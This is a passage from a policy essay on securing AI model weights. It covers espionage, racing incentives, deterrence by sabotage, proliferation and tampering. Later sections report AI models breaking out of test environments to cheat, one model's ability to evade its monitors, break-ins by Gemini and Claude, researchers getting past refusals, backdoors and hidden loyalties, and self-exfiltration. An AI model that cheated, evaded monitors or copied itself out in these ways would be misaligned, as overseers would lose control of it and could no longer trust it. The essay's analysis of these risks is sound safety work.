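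In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. Such low trust can be enough for the firms to stop because racing is extremely dangerous in the example. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms may either agree to stop together or race until disaster strikes. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race. If it takes less than 0.6, two reasonable firms will very probably stop.

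So partial access, such as a few informers in a rival company, could be worse than none. The danger is probably smaller when a firm can resume development after a pause, as in Fudenberg and Koh's other model, because it then loses less by stopping alone. But if trust falls so low that a firm puts the chance of its rival being reasonable below about 5%, the firm in this example won't stop first even with instant news. Discovered spying may both damage trust and improve information, and the damage can cancel out the benefit.

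### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for letting rivals watch each other. It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore disable the project first.

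They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It has several rungs of escalation:

- Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
- Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run. Stealing the weights is on this rung too.
- Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
- Physical attacks on the same targets.
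- Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish observing a project from copying it. They want states to be able to see dangerous projects, but want to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They suggest placing data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them against attack, and making clear in advance what each side would do. The main activity they want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

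A simple calculation shows why detection is so important to the plan. Let V be the value to a state of winning outright, W the value of carrying on with ordinary, permitted AI development, and q the chance that a rival notices a forbidden project in time and manages to disable it. If a disabled project is worth nothing, the state will be deterred when

(1 − q) × V < W

With V = 100 and W = 40, q has to be more than 60% for the threat to work. If rivals notice 90% of such projects and can disable 80% of those, q is 72% and the threat works. If better security halves their chance of noticing, q falls to 36% and the threat fails. Stopping all espionage could therefore undermine this form of deterrence.

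### Would it work?

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to several critics of deterrence. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues object that a state would lose its programme whether it gave it up or was attacked, so it might as well try. In the calculation above, this makes W zero, so a threat works only if it is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should limit the threat to especially dangerous methods. This is a good answer as long as rivals can tell permitted work from forbidden work, because W is well above zero if a state can obey and keep most of its programme.

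States may find it difficult to detect a rival's recursion in time to respond. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can't observe each other's AI development well and that sudden advances could surprise them. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning lines. But if the projections are wrong, a state might find out too late. Drawing the line earlier would give states more time, but it would also forbid more ordinary work, which lowers W and weakens deterrence.

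Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a victim might not know who had attacked it, which would weaken any comparison with nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger reply to this objection, which is that MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

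The most serious worry for an impartial observer is a mistaken attack. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is a danger, but say it comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are partly right, because a frightened government might attack a data centre regardless of what anyone had written. But they also recommend that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects, and a government with many attacks prepared may be quicker to use one.

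Better observation would reduce the danger of a mistake, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspection. Deterrence could then be a useful step towards an agreement. Without inspection, rivals would spy on each other, prepare attacks on each other's data centres and have to guess when to launch them.

### Can rivals get the same knowledge openly?

Voluntary disclosure is the simplest substitute for spying, but a project can lie about its progress. Khrushchev's boasts were a form of disclosure, and they made the missile race worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by proving what it could do. But proof would have revealed the weakness of Soviet forces, which Khrushchev was bluffing to hide.

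Outside evaluators could make disclosure more credible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let a group such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, permanently observe their internal research. Rivals would then learn about rapid progress before the resulting model was released. Anthropic has promised evaluators permanent access, but its rivals would get this early notice only if the evaluators could see everything relevant and reported their findings promptly.

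Inspection between hostile states is harder, because an inspector who can check a project may also learn how to copy it. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. But the two governments later accepted one kind of spying as part of an agreement. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, each promised not to interfere with the satellites that the other used to check compliance.

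Hendrycks and colleagues propose an AI inspector that would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. The inspector could be more discreet than a human, who can't forget a secret after seeing it. But both sides would have to trust its software, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it or was running a hidden project elsewhere.

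Spying will keep some advantages over open methods such as inspections, since it needs nobody's permission and can reveal what a government leaves out of its declarations. Open methods may still be better overall, because they can give both sides the same information at the same time, do less damage to trust, and don't have to involve transferring any technology. A state might also need less from its spies if inspectors had already covered the declared sites.

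### Does security against copying also block the view?

Some protections stop theft without hiding how far a project has got. If a data centre limits its outgoing data, an observer can still count the buildings, estimate their power use and test any model on sale. Requiring several people to approve a transfer of weights doesn't hide much either.

Protecting algorithmic secrets is different, because the compartments, vetting and isolation it requires would also hide a company's progress and intentions. A rival would find it harder to notice a secret race unless the company also let in evaluators or inspectors.

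Protecting the weights would also make some sabotage harder, because hackers can't tamper with weights they can't reach. But it wouldn't hide a data centre's cooling system or protect its power supply from attack. A state could therefore protect its models from theft and still be vulnerable enough for the kind of deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues describe, provided its rivals could tell what it was building.

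## Would projects race harder if they could not be robbed?

Better security probably makes winning the race more valuable to rivals. The effect looks small for today's companies, because a company loses few customers when a spy agency copies its model. It could be much larger for governments, although fear of theft might also make a government hurry.

### A prize that thieves can take

Suppose a project spends tens of billions of dollars on the most powerful AI system in the world, and its rival copies the system a week later. Winning is then worth less than the project hoped, and the rival loses little by coming second. If both sides expect this, neither has much reason to cut corners to finish first. Better security lets the winner keep its lead, so both sides have more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing.

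Peter Jordan's *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the idea to its extremes. In a world where anyone can easily steal any model, training one brings no profit or military advantage. Only a rich group that wanted everybody to have advanced AI would pay for it, as philanthropy. In a world where theft is impossible, the first company or country to succeed could dominate all the others, so everyone has a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world lies somewhere between the two, and Jordan suspects that each step towards the secure one makes racing more appealing. (The post leaves out the misuse of stolen models, and says that anyone who worries mainly about misuse has a much stronger case for security.)

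### What each side stands to gain

A simple table makes the argument more precise. Let W be the value to a project of winning and keeping its lead, and L the value of losing to a rival that keeps its lead. Let q be the chance that the loser steals the winner's system. Theft leaves the two projects level, and each then gets value M.

| | No theft (chance 1 − q) | Theft (chance q) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
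| Project wins | W | M | (1 − q)W + qM |
| Project loses | L | M | (1 − q)L + qM |

The stake in the race is the difference between the two averages:

stake = (1 − q)(W − L)

Suppose that W is 100, L is 0 and M is 50. Suppose also that hurrying would raise a project's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that the money spent and the extra danger to the project would together amount to a loss of 10.

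| Chance of theft | Value of winning | Value of losing | Stake | Gain from hurrying, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 45 | 10 | 2 |
| 60% | 70 | 30 | 40 | 8 |
| 30% | 85 | 15 | 70 | 14 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The project hurries only if the chance of theft is below 50%. Cutting that chance from 60% to 30% therefore makes the race more dangerous, while cutting it from 90% to 60%, or from 30% to zero, changes nothing.

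If only one of the two projects cuts its chance of being robbed from 60% to 30%, the stake rises to 55, rather than the 70 it would reach if both did. The stake rises for both projects, because winning is worth more to the protected project and losing is worse for its rival.

The formula assumes that theft leaves the projects tied, but a thief with few chips would stay well behind. If theft removed only a tenth of the winner's advantage, the stake would be 94 with a 60% chance of theft and 97 with a 30% chance. Better security would then hardly encourage racing, but it would also do less good, because the theft it prevented would hardly have shortened the lead.

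### Early thefts and late ones

A theft during the race shortens the leader's lead, while the expectation of a theft afterwards lowers the stake. The model in *Racing to the precipice* can be used to compare the two effects. In its main example, the risk of catastrophe is 25%, and a theft that halves the lead raises it to 62.5%. The risk after that theft is only 40% if both teams also expect an even chance that the loser will steal the winner's finished system, and that each would then get a value halfway between winning and losing. This is because the follower has less reason to overtake. If the first theft never happens but both teams still expect the later one, the risk is zero.

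The worst combination is therefore weak security now and strong security later. This could plausibly happen if a government secured its AI companies only after a rival had stolen a model that speeds up research. The rival would already be close behind, and both sides would expect the winner to keep whatever it built next. Earlier protection would at least have preserved the lead.

The best combination in the model is a well-protected race followed by a shared prize, and sharing a prize doesn't require theft. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two countries deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. A catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, whichever caused it. Its cost therefore drops out when a country compares going first with letting its rival go first. Each country deploys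 once the value of the prize passes

I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

where I is the cost of deploying, π is the chance that the system is safe, and S is the loser's share of the prize. If theft has a chance q of happening and splits the prize evenly, S is q/2, so the first factor in the denominator becomes 1 − q, as in the stake.

For example, let I be 10 and π 80%, and let a catastrophe cost each country 100. If the winner takes everything, the countries deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, but it would have to be worth 62.5 to justify the risk to both of them. They would wait that long only if the loser's share were 40%, which corresponds to an 80% chance of theft.

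Tan recommends a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will share its gains. This would lower the stake without giving anyone a dangerous system, but the loser would have to trust a winner that might be strong enough to break the agreement. The result also assumes that the rival will deploy if the first country waits. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

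Gan's model gives some idea of how strongly companies might respond. In it, three companies compete for a commercial prize, which each is more likely to win the earlier it arrives.

| How much a head start helps | Computing power spent on better models | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as in the baseline | 8% | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% |
| Twice as much | 95% | 81% |

Expected theft would make a head start less useful, as in the first row, and better security would move the companies towards the third. The risk rises by only six points in the third row because the companies were already going fast and can spend at most 95% in the model. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would spend 50% in the baseline, which means the model assumes that the prize is a powerful motive and isn't evidence for it.

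### Is racing pointless if a lead can be stolen?

Some arguments against racing rely on weak security. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is not in any country's own interest. People who favour racing usually hope for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country could get one, partly because companies can't stop a capable state from stealing their models, which could let a rival keep catching up.

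They express the argument in made-up units of value. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They then lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1 because racing is dangerous, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is unlikely. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

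This only narrowly avoids a race, since holding back merely ties with racing if the rival holds back, and racing still gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. But theft should also help the country that held back, because it can steal the winner's system, yet its payoff here is still 0. Suppose instead that theft gives both countries 2, halfway between 4 and 0, and that theft is the only obstacle to a decisive advantage.

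| Chance of theft | Rival holds back: race / hold back | Rival races: race / hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
| 25% | 3.5 / 3 | 1 / 0.5 |
| 50% | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 75% | 2.5 / 3 | 1 / 1.5 |

Whatever the rival does, holding back is better if the chance of theft is 75%, and racing is better if it is 25%. The turning point in the table is 50%, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so this is not an estimate of the real one. Still, the table shows that better security could undo this part of their case.

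They accept that AI might help companies become secure, but argue that racing would still be dangerous and that a small lead might still not be decisive. A rival could also sabotage the leader, though strong security would make that harder too. They point out that if hackers and saboteurs could no longer reach a project, a rival that wanted to stop it might be able to do so only with missiles. Someone who opposes racing because leads don't last should therefore want an agreement in place before security becomes very good.

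### Why do investors keep paying?

If expected theft discouraged investment, AI companies should have had trouble raising money. But OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round explicitly to build AGI, even though several governments could probably have stolen the result. Jordan admits to being confused by this.

One explanation is that the most likely thieves don't take much revenue from AI companies. An intelligence agency could use a stolen model for hacking or weapons research without taking any of OpenAI's customers. An American competitor that ran stolen weights would risk lawsuits and prosecution, so the law already protects companies from some of the rivals they worry about most. So q might be high for a government concerned with military power and low for an investor concerned with sales.

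Companies can also make money from a short lead. Distillation and open releases already let rivals follow the best models within months, yet investment has grown, presumably because customers pay for the newest model and companies keep producing new ones.

If these explanations are right, better security would give companies little extra reason to race. They are much less reassuring about governments, because a lead of a few months is enough to sell subscriptions but may not be enough to win a war. Investors may also not have thought about theft, in which case better security wouldn't encourage them now but might after a famous theft made them nervous.

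### What happens to companies that are robbed

The economists Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, modelled two rival firms, either of which may benefit from the other's invention. They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. That supports Jordan's argument, at least for firms that want profits and expect to be copied.

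*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. Firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully showed no such fall. One of these was the paint company Valspar, where an employee downloaded secrets for a competitor but was caught before delivering them. This suggests that the theft itself caused the losses.

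The 40% fall in research doesn't by itself show that theft discourages investment, because revenue fell by about as much, which is what would happen if the victims had simply shrunk. The fall also came after the theft, whereas Jordan's argument depends on companies investing less because they expect to be robbed. Kao and Tadepalli found little sign that firms think this way. Victims went on hiring Chinese scientists and engineers, stayed in the Chinese market, and didn't discuss espionage with investors. If a theft changes so little about how a firm manages its research, the possibility of one probably changes less.

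The size of the losses is also in doubt. In *Surprisingly Small*, Searle and Vivian (2021) studied listed firms that were victims in American criminal cases over trade secrets, and found much less damage than they expected. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research and whose key technologies are well established. Frontier AI companies spend heavily on research, and their technology is still changing quickly. A stolen model soon becomes outdated, so a company can recover from a theft by building the next one. This suggests that expected theft does little to restrain AI companies, but it is almost no evidence about governments, which don't race for revenue.

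### Using a system before somebody takes it

Fear of theft can also make a leader less careful. Suppose a government has a finished system, and using it first would give the government a lasting advantage worth 100. Using it now carries a 20% risk of disaster, and six months of testing would cut that to 10%. If a rival steals the system during those months, the advantage is worth only 50, and a disaster is worth 0.

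Acting now is worth 80 on average. Waiting is worth 90 − 45p, where p is the chance of theft during the tests. The government therefore waits only if p is below about 22%. If better security cut p from 30% to 10%, the government would finish the tests and halve the risk of disaster.

Better security reduces the rush to use a system only if using it first would secure the advantage. A company that sells access to a model can't secure its advantage this way, because rivals can still copy the model after its release. A government that believed in a decisive strategic advantage might think it could. Such a government would also care most about what is at stake, so better security would give it more reason to rush to finish a system and less reason to rush to use it.

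Security also gives a cautious leader more time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and longer if fewer ideas reach it. (Security that also hid the leader's progress could have the opposite effect, since Fudenberg and Koh found that a hidden lead makes it more tempting to break a shared slowdown.)

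### How to tell whether the effect is large

A confirmed theft of a leading model would be a good test of whether expected theft discourages racing. If it does, companies that had lost nothing should also cut their research plans, because they would now expect to be robbed too. If only the victim cut back, lost revenue would be the more likely cause.

A strict national security standard would provide another test. If the chance of stealing the winner's system does much to slow foreign rivals, they should speed up once they realise they can no longer count on it. The clearest evidence would be a government that had planned to rely on theft and then funded a large project of its own. A rise in spending alone would be weak evidence, since AI budgets have been growing anyway.

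## Who else could end up with a stolen system?

Each theft of a dangerous model adds at least one operator, and it can add many more if the thief sells the weights, leaks them or loses them to another thief. This gives an impartial observer a reason to oppose theft even if no race is under way. The strength of that reason depends mostly on how soon anyone could legally download an equally capable model.

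### From one thief to many

A thief can sell a stolen file and still keep it. Banerjee thinks some states might pay more than $100 million for the weights of a leading model, though probably not while free models are only months behind. A hacker or employee who believes that everyone should have access to AI might publish the weights instead. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Llama, a model that Meta had been giving to almost anyone who asked. Meta planned to release it anyway, so the leak did little harm.

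A stolen system could also leak through the thief's own staff. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, calculated the chance of a leak from an AI company. If 50 employees can read the weights and each is 98% certain not to leak them, the chance of no leak is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If a thief then gives the file to 50 equally reliable people of its own, the chance of no leak from either group falls to 13%.

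A state would have good reasons to guard what it stole. Publishing the weights would help its rivals and might arm terrorists. It would also damage the state's diplomatic relations, because the developer could prove the theft. Banerjee suggests, for instance, training the model in advance to respond to a secret passphrase.

But states don't always keep sensitive technology to themselves. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within weeks, other attackers used one of them to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

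### Counting operators

The sum used earlier for total risk covers races that somebody wins. A different formula covers catastrophes that any operator could cause at any time. Suppose that n operators run a dangerous system, and that each independently has a chance p per year of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so within t years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

The table uses an invented value of 0.1% for p.

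| Operators | Risk over one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |

As long as the total risk is small, doubling the number of operators roughly doubles it. This calculation is impartial because it doesn't depend on who the operators are or which country they are from.

In a race, theft by an unusually careful project can lower the risk, because that project may win in place of a careless one. Here a careful thief doesn't replace anyone, so even a small chance that it causes a disaster adds to the total risk.

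The formula exaggerates the danger if operators would all fail for the same reason. If half of each operator's risk came from a single flaw in the model that would cause a catastrophe either for all of them or for none, a hundred operators would together run a risk of about 5% a year instead of 10%.

The view that risk grows with the number of operators seems to imply that a single operator is safest, but a single operator might use its position to establish a permanent tyranny. A second or third could prevent that, so someone who worries about tyranny might not want as few operators as possible. A hundredth operator, however, seems to add only risk.

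### What a thief leaves behind

A company that sells access to a model can watch how customers use it, ban those who misuse it, and withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs separate software to detect abuse, treats suspicious accounts more strictly, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the weights, and the thief can remove those with further training.

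Monitoring matters because refusals sometimes fail. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of researchers trying to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Some found ways around the restrictions after the model first refused. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments, so the researchers may have meant no harm. Anthropic noticed because the researchers were using its service, and it would not have known about people running a stolen copy.

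If later tests reveal an unexpected danger, the developer can correct its own service but can't recall or correct the stolen copies. Stolen weights lose much of their value in a race once better models appear, but Nevo points out that this does little to reduce the risk of misuse. A model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its successor comes out, unless defences have improved.

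### What the models can do

Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that power grids and water systems may go years without repairs, partly because they can't stop running.

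A cyberattack alone would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. A biological attack is more worrying because a pathogen can spread by itself. MCNAIR notes in a review of Anthropic's assessments that the company treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic judged that one of these models, Mythos 5, could not give such help with new kinds of weapons, but it was much less sure of this than it had been about earlier models.

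### A model is not a laboratory

Weapons also require materials, equipment and skill. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. The groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly, and some people concluded that hands-on skill was a strong barrier.

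*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the novices' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. It found that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and method, whereas the original analysis implied that 56 had chosen the right materials. Many of the others had received bad advice from the models, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate at the hands-on stage might have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

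This makes the trial less reassuring, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been more able than the rest, in which case the average novice would succeed less than 41% of the time even with better advice.

Specialists disagree about how much inexperience limits misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. According to Digi24, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise rather than replacing it. On that view, the more immediate danger comes from organisations and states that already have laboratories.

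The number of dangerous operators is therefore much smaller than the number of people with the file. Suppose a leaked model reaches 10,000 groups, one in 100 of them wants to kill on a huge scale, and one in 100 of those has a suitable laboratory. The leak then adds one dangerous operator. But such groups exist. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

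Someone who wanted to set an AI agent loose would need only the model and some chips. Less than a month after GPT-4 came out in 2023, a user built an agent on it called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It failed because the model wasn't good enough at planning. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single capable agent without safeguards could cause a catastrophe. However, governments and companies would have far more copies of similar models, and far more chips, to use against it.

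### How long would protection last?

If dangerous abilities soon become available to everyone, preventing theft only delays the danger. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a thief who publishes a closed model brings the danger forward by months. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) expects risky abilities to spread gradually, by several routes, to very many actors, and compares the problem to climate change.

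A few months may be enough to repair a lot of software but would help much less in biology. In a July 2026 post on open-weight models, Anthropic worried that capable models could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, whereas building defences would take years even in the best case. Protection from theft would therefore help most if governments also stopped developers from publishing equally dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Anthropic opposes a general ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies have urged Washington not to restrict open models.

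The next table, again with invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. A state that steals the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe with them, and would otherwise have built an equal model itself four months later. A hundred smaller groups can't build such a model, but each would have a 0.01% chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe if it got the weights.

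| What happens to the stolen weights | Added risk if an equal open model appears after four months | Added risk if none appears for five years |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps them secure | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| The state has a 10% chance of leaking them to all the groups at once | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Somebody publishes them immediately | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Theft by a state that guards the weights adds very little risk, because the state would soon have had a similar model anyway. Publishing the weights is more than ten times as bad, even in the middle column. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think that releasing the weights of a model capable of building weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower. They also expect great powers to cooperate against terrorists, as the United States and Russia did when they secured nuclear material after the Soviet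 Union collapsed.

### Tampering

An intruder who can change a model may be more dangerous than one who copies it. A spy or employee might plant a fault that appears only in a war. They might also give the model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it can help a particular person or government take power.

The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, shows how far such a change could spread. Hackers whom experts link to Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, a company whose software other organisations use to manage their computer networks. They altered the system that assembled the finished product, so the company's programmers saw only their own code while customers received a version with a secret way in. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for further attack, including several US government departments. The hackers went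 undetected for about 14 months, according to Nevo.

A similar change to an AI model would reach every customer at once. If armies and ministries relied on the model, a hidden loyalty might help someone establish a permanent tyranny.

Only some protections against theft also prevent tampering. For example, limiting how much data can leave a building doesn't prevent harmful changes to the model. Requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, recording what they do, and vetting staff all help with both. But none of these would stop a company's own leaders from ordering staff to build a hidden loyalty into the model, so outsiders would need a way to check for one.

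Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could deter thieves from using stolen weights by announcing that the weights contain backdoors. But if the backdoors were real, anyone who learned how to trigger them could also attack the company's customers.

### A system that leaves by itself

A model might also steal its own weights. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that an AI pursuing its own goals could copy its weights to poorly monitored data centres, where it would be hard to eradicate. The AI would then be an additional operator of the system, with goals that nobody had chosen.

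OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the test they were taking. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) describes no attempt by the models to copy themselves. But the case shows that a model can break out while pursuing an ordinary task, even when escape isn't its goal.

OpenAI later based tests on the incident, giving models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. These abilities make its good behaviour harder to verify. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models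 from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents.

A limit on outgoing data slows the removal of weights, whether by a spy or by the model itself. The model may be harder to stop, because developers increasingly use AI to write and check their software, perhaps including the software that enforces the limit. Keeping the weights in the building doesn't stop a model from doing harm through the connections it is allowed to use.

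Theft also makes loss of control more likely. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically, but a thief would have to build a similar monitoring system or run the model without one. If the model escaped, little else would contain it, since Anthropic says plans for dealing with AI systems outside their developers' control are less developed than plans for biological and cyber threats.

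### If the argument from races fails

If a smaller lead has no effect on how careful projects are, a theft by a state with a 10% chance of a leak adds between 0.07 and 0.5 percentage points of existential risk in the table above. In the illustration that weighed the conflicting race models, a major theft added 1.5 points. These figures are invented and can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the case for stopping states would be several times weaker without the argument about races.

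The case for preventing publication, tampering and escape would hardly change, since it never depended on a race. Many of the same measures help with all three, including separate networks, strict control over who can read or change the weights, and checks on insiders. These would probably be worth an observer's support even if racing were harmless. (Whether to aim for protection against criminals or against states is partly a question of cost.)

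OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is some evidence that containment alone can justify expensive security. The company was responding to its own models getting out rather than to a theft, though it also had its reputation to protect. It paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and began encrypting saved copies of its models. OpenAI said that raising its standards had caused great cost and delays to its research.

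## What does tighter security cost in safety?

Guarding model weights need not do much harm to safety, because outsiders can judge whether a model is dangerous without being able to copy it. The secrecy, vetting and state control that often accompany strong security do more harm.

### Security without secrecy

Security stops people from accessing something without permission, while secrecy stops them from knowing about it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay safe even if the enemy learned exactly how it worked, as long as the key stayed secret. Computer security specialists now apply this principle widely (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*).

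A model's weights need to stay secret, but a company can still publish what the model can do, which tests it failed and how many people must approve a transfer of the weights. Reading this information doesn't give a thief the weights.

Algorithmic secrets are different because the thief wants the idea itself. A company can protect an idea only by keeping it from people, including those who might use it to explain why a model misbehaves. This is another reason to concentrate on protecting the weights, as Brundage recommends.

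Hall and colleagues concede that hiding how a system works gives it some protection, since attackers first have to work that out. But a company that relies on this may feel safer than it is. They say decades of experience suggest that hidden systems tend to end up weaker.

### Fewer people looking for faults

Tighter security can reduce safety partly because fewer people can find the flaws in a hidden system. The software industry benefits from outsiders who look for flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Many companies pay for such reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier, cited by Hall and colleagues, cautions that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix what they find.

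Outsiders have exposed some dangerous behaviour by AI models. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's models a week before OpenAI announced it. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Companies also find some problems themselves. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by Claude when it reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs.

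Hugging Face and the newspaper didn't need Gemini's weights or OpenAI's training methods, so the companies could have guarded both perfectly without making these incidents harder to discover. A rule that classified every AI incident as a security matter would have done much more harm.

Other faults, such as a hidden loyalty, are harder to find from outside. If 20 employees examine a model and each independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that they all miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table shows what 40 outside researchers might add.

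| Outsiders' access | Each outsider's chance of noticing the fault | Chance that everyone misses it | Chance that an outsider leaks the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36% | 0% |
| They can only question the model | 1% | 24% | 0% |
| They receive a copy of the weights | 5% | 5% | 55% |

(The last figure assumes that each outsider is 98% certain not to leak, as in Nevo's example about employees. The calculation also treats everyone's chances as independent, but colleagues with similar training may all overlook the same thing.)

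A company can avoid most of this trade-off by letting outsiders study the model's inner workings on company computers, with software that prevents copying. Its chance of missing the fault could then be close to 5%, without the 55% chance of a leak.

Companies want to protect more than the weights. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI later made the same promise. But the evaluators haven't received all of that access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. So protecting secrets can reduce scrutiny even at companies that have asked for more of it.

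### Walls inside a project

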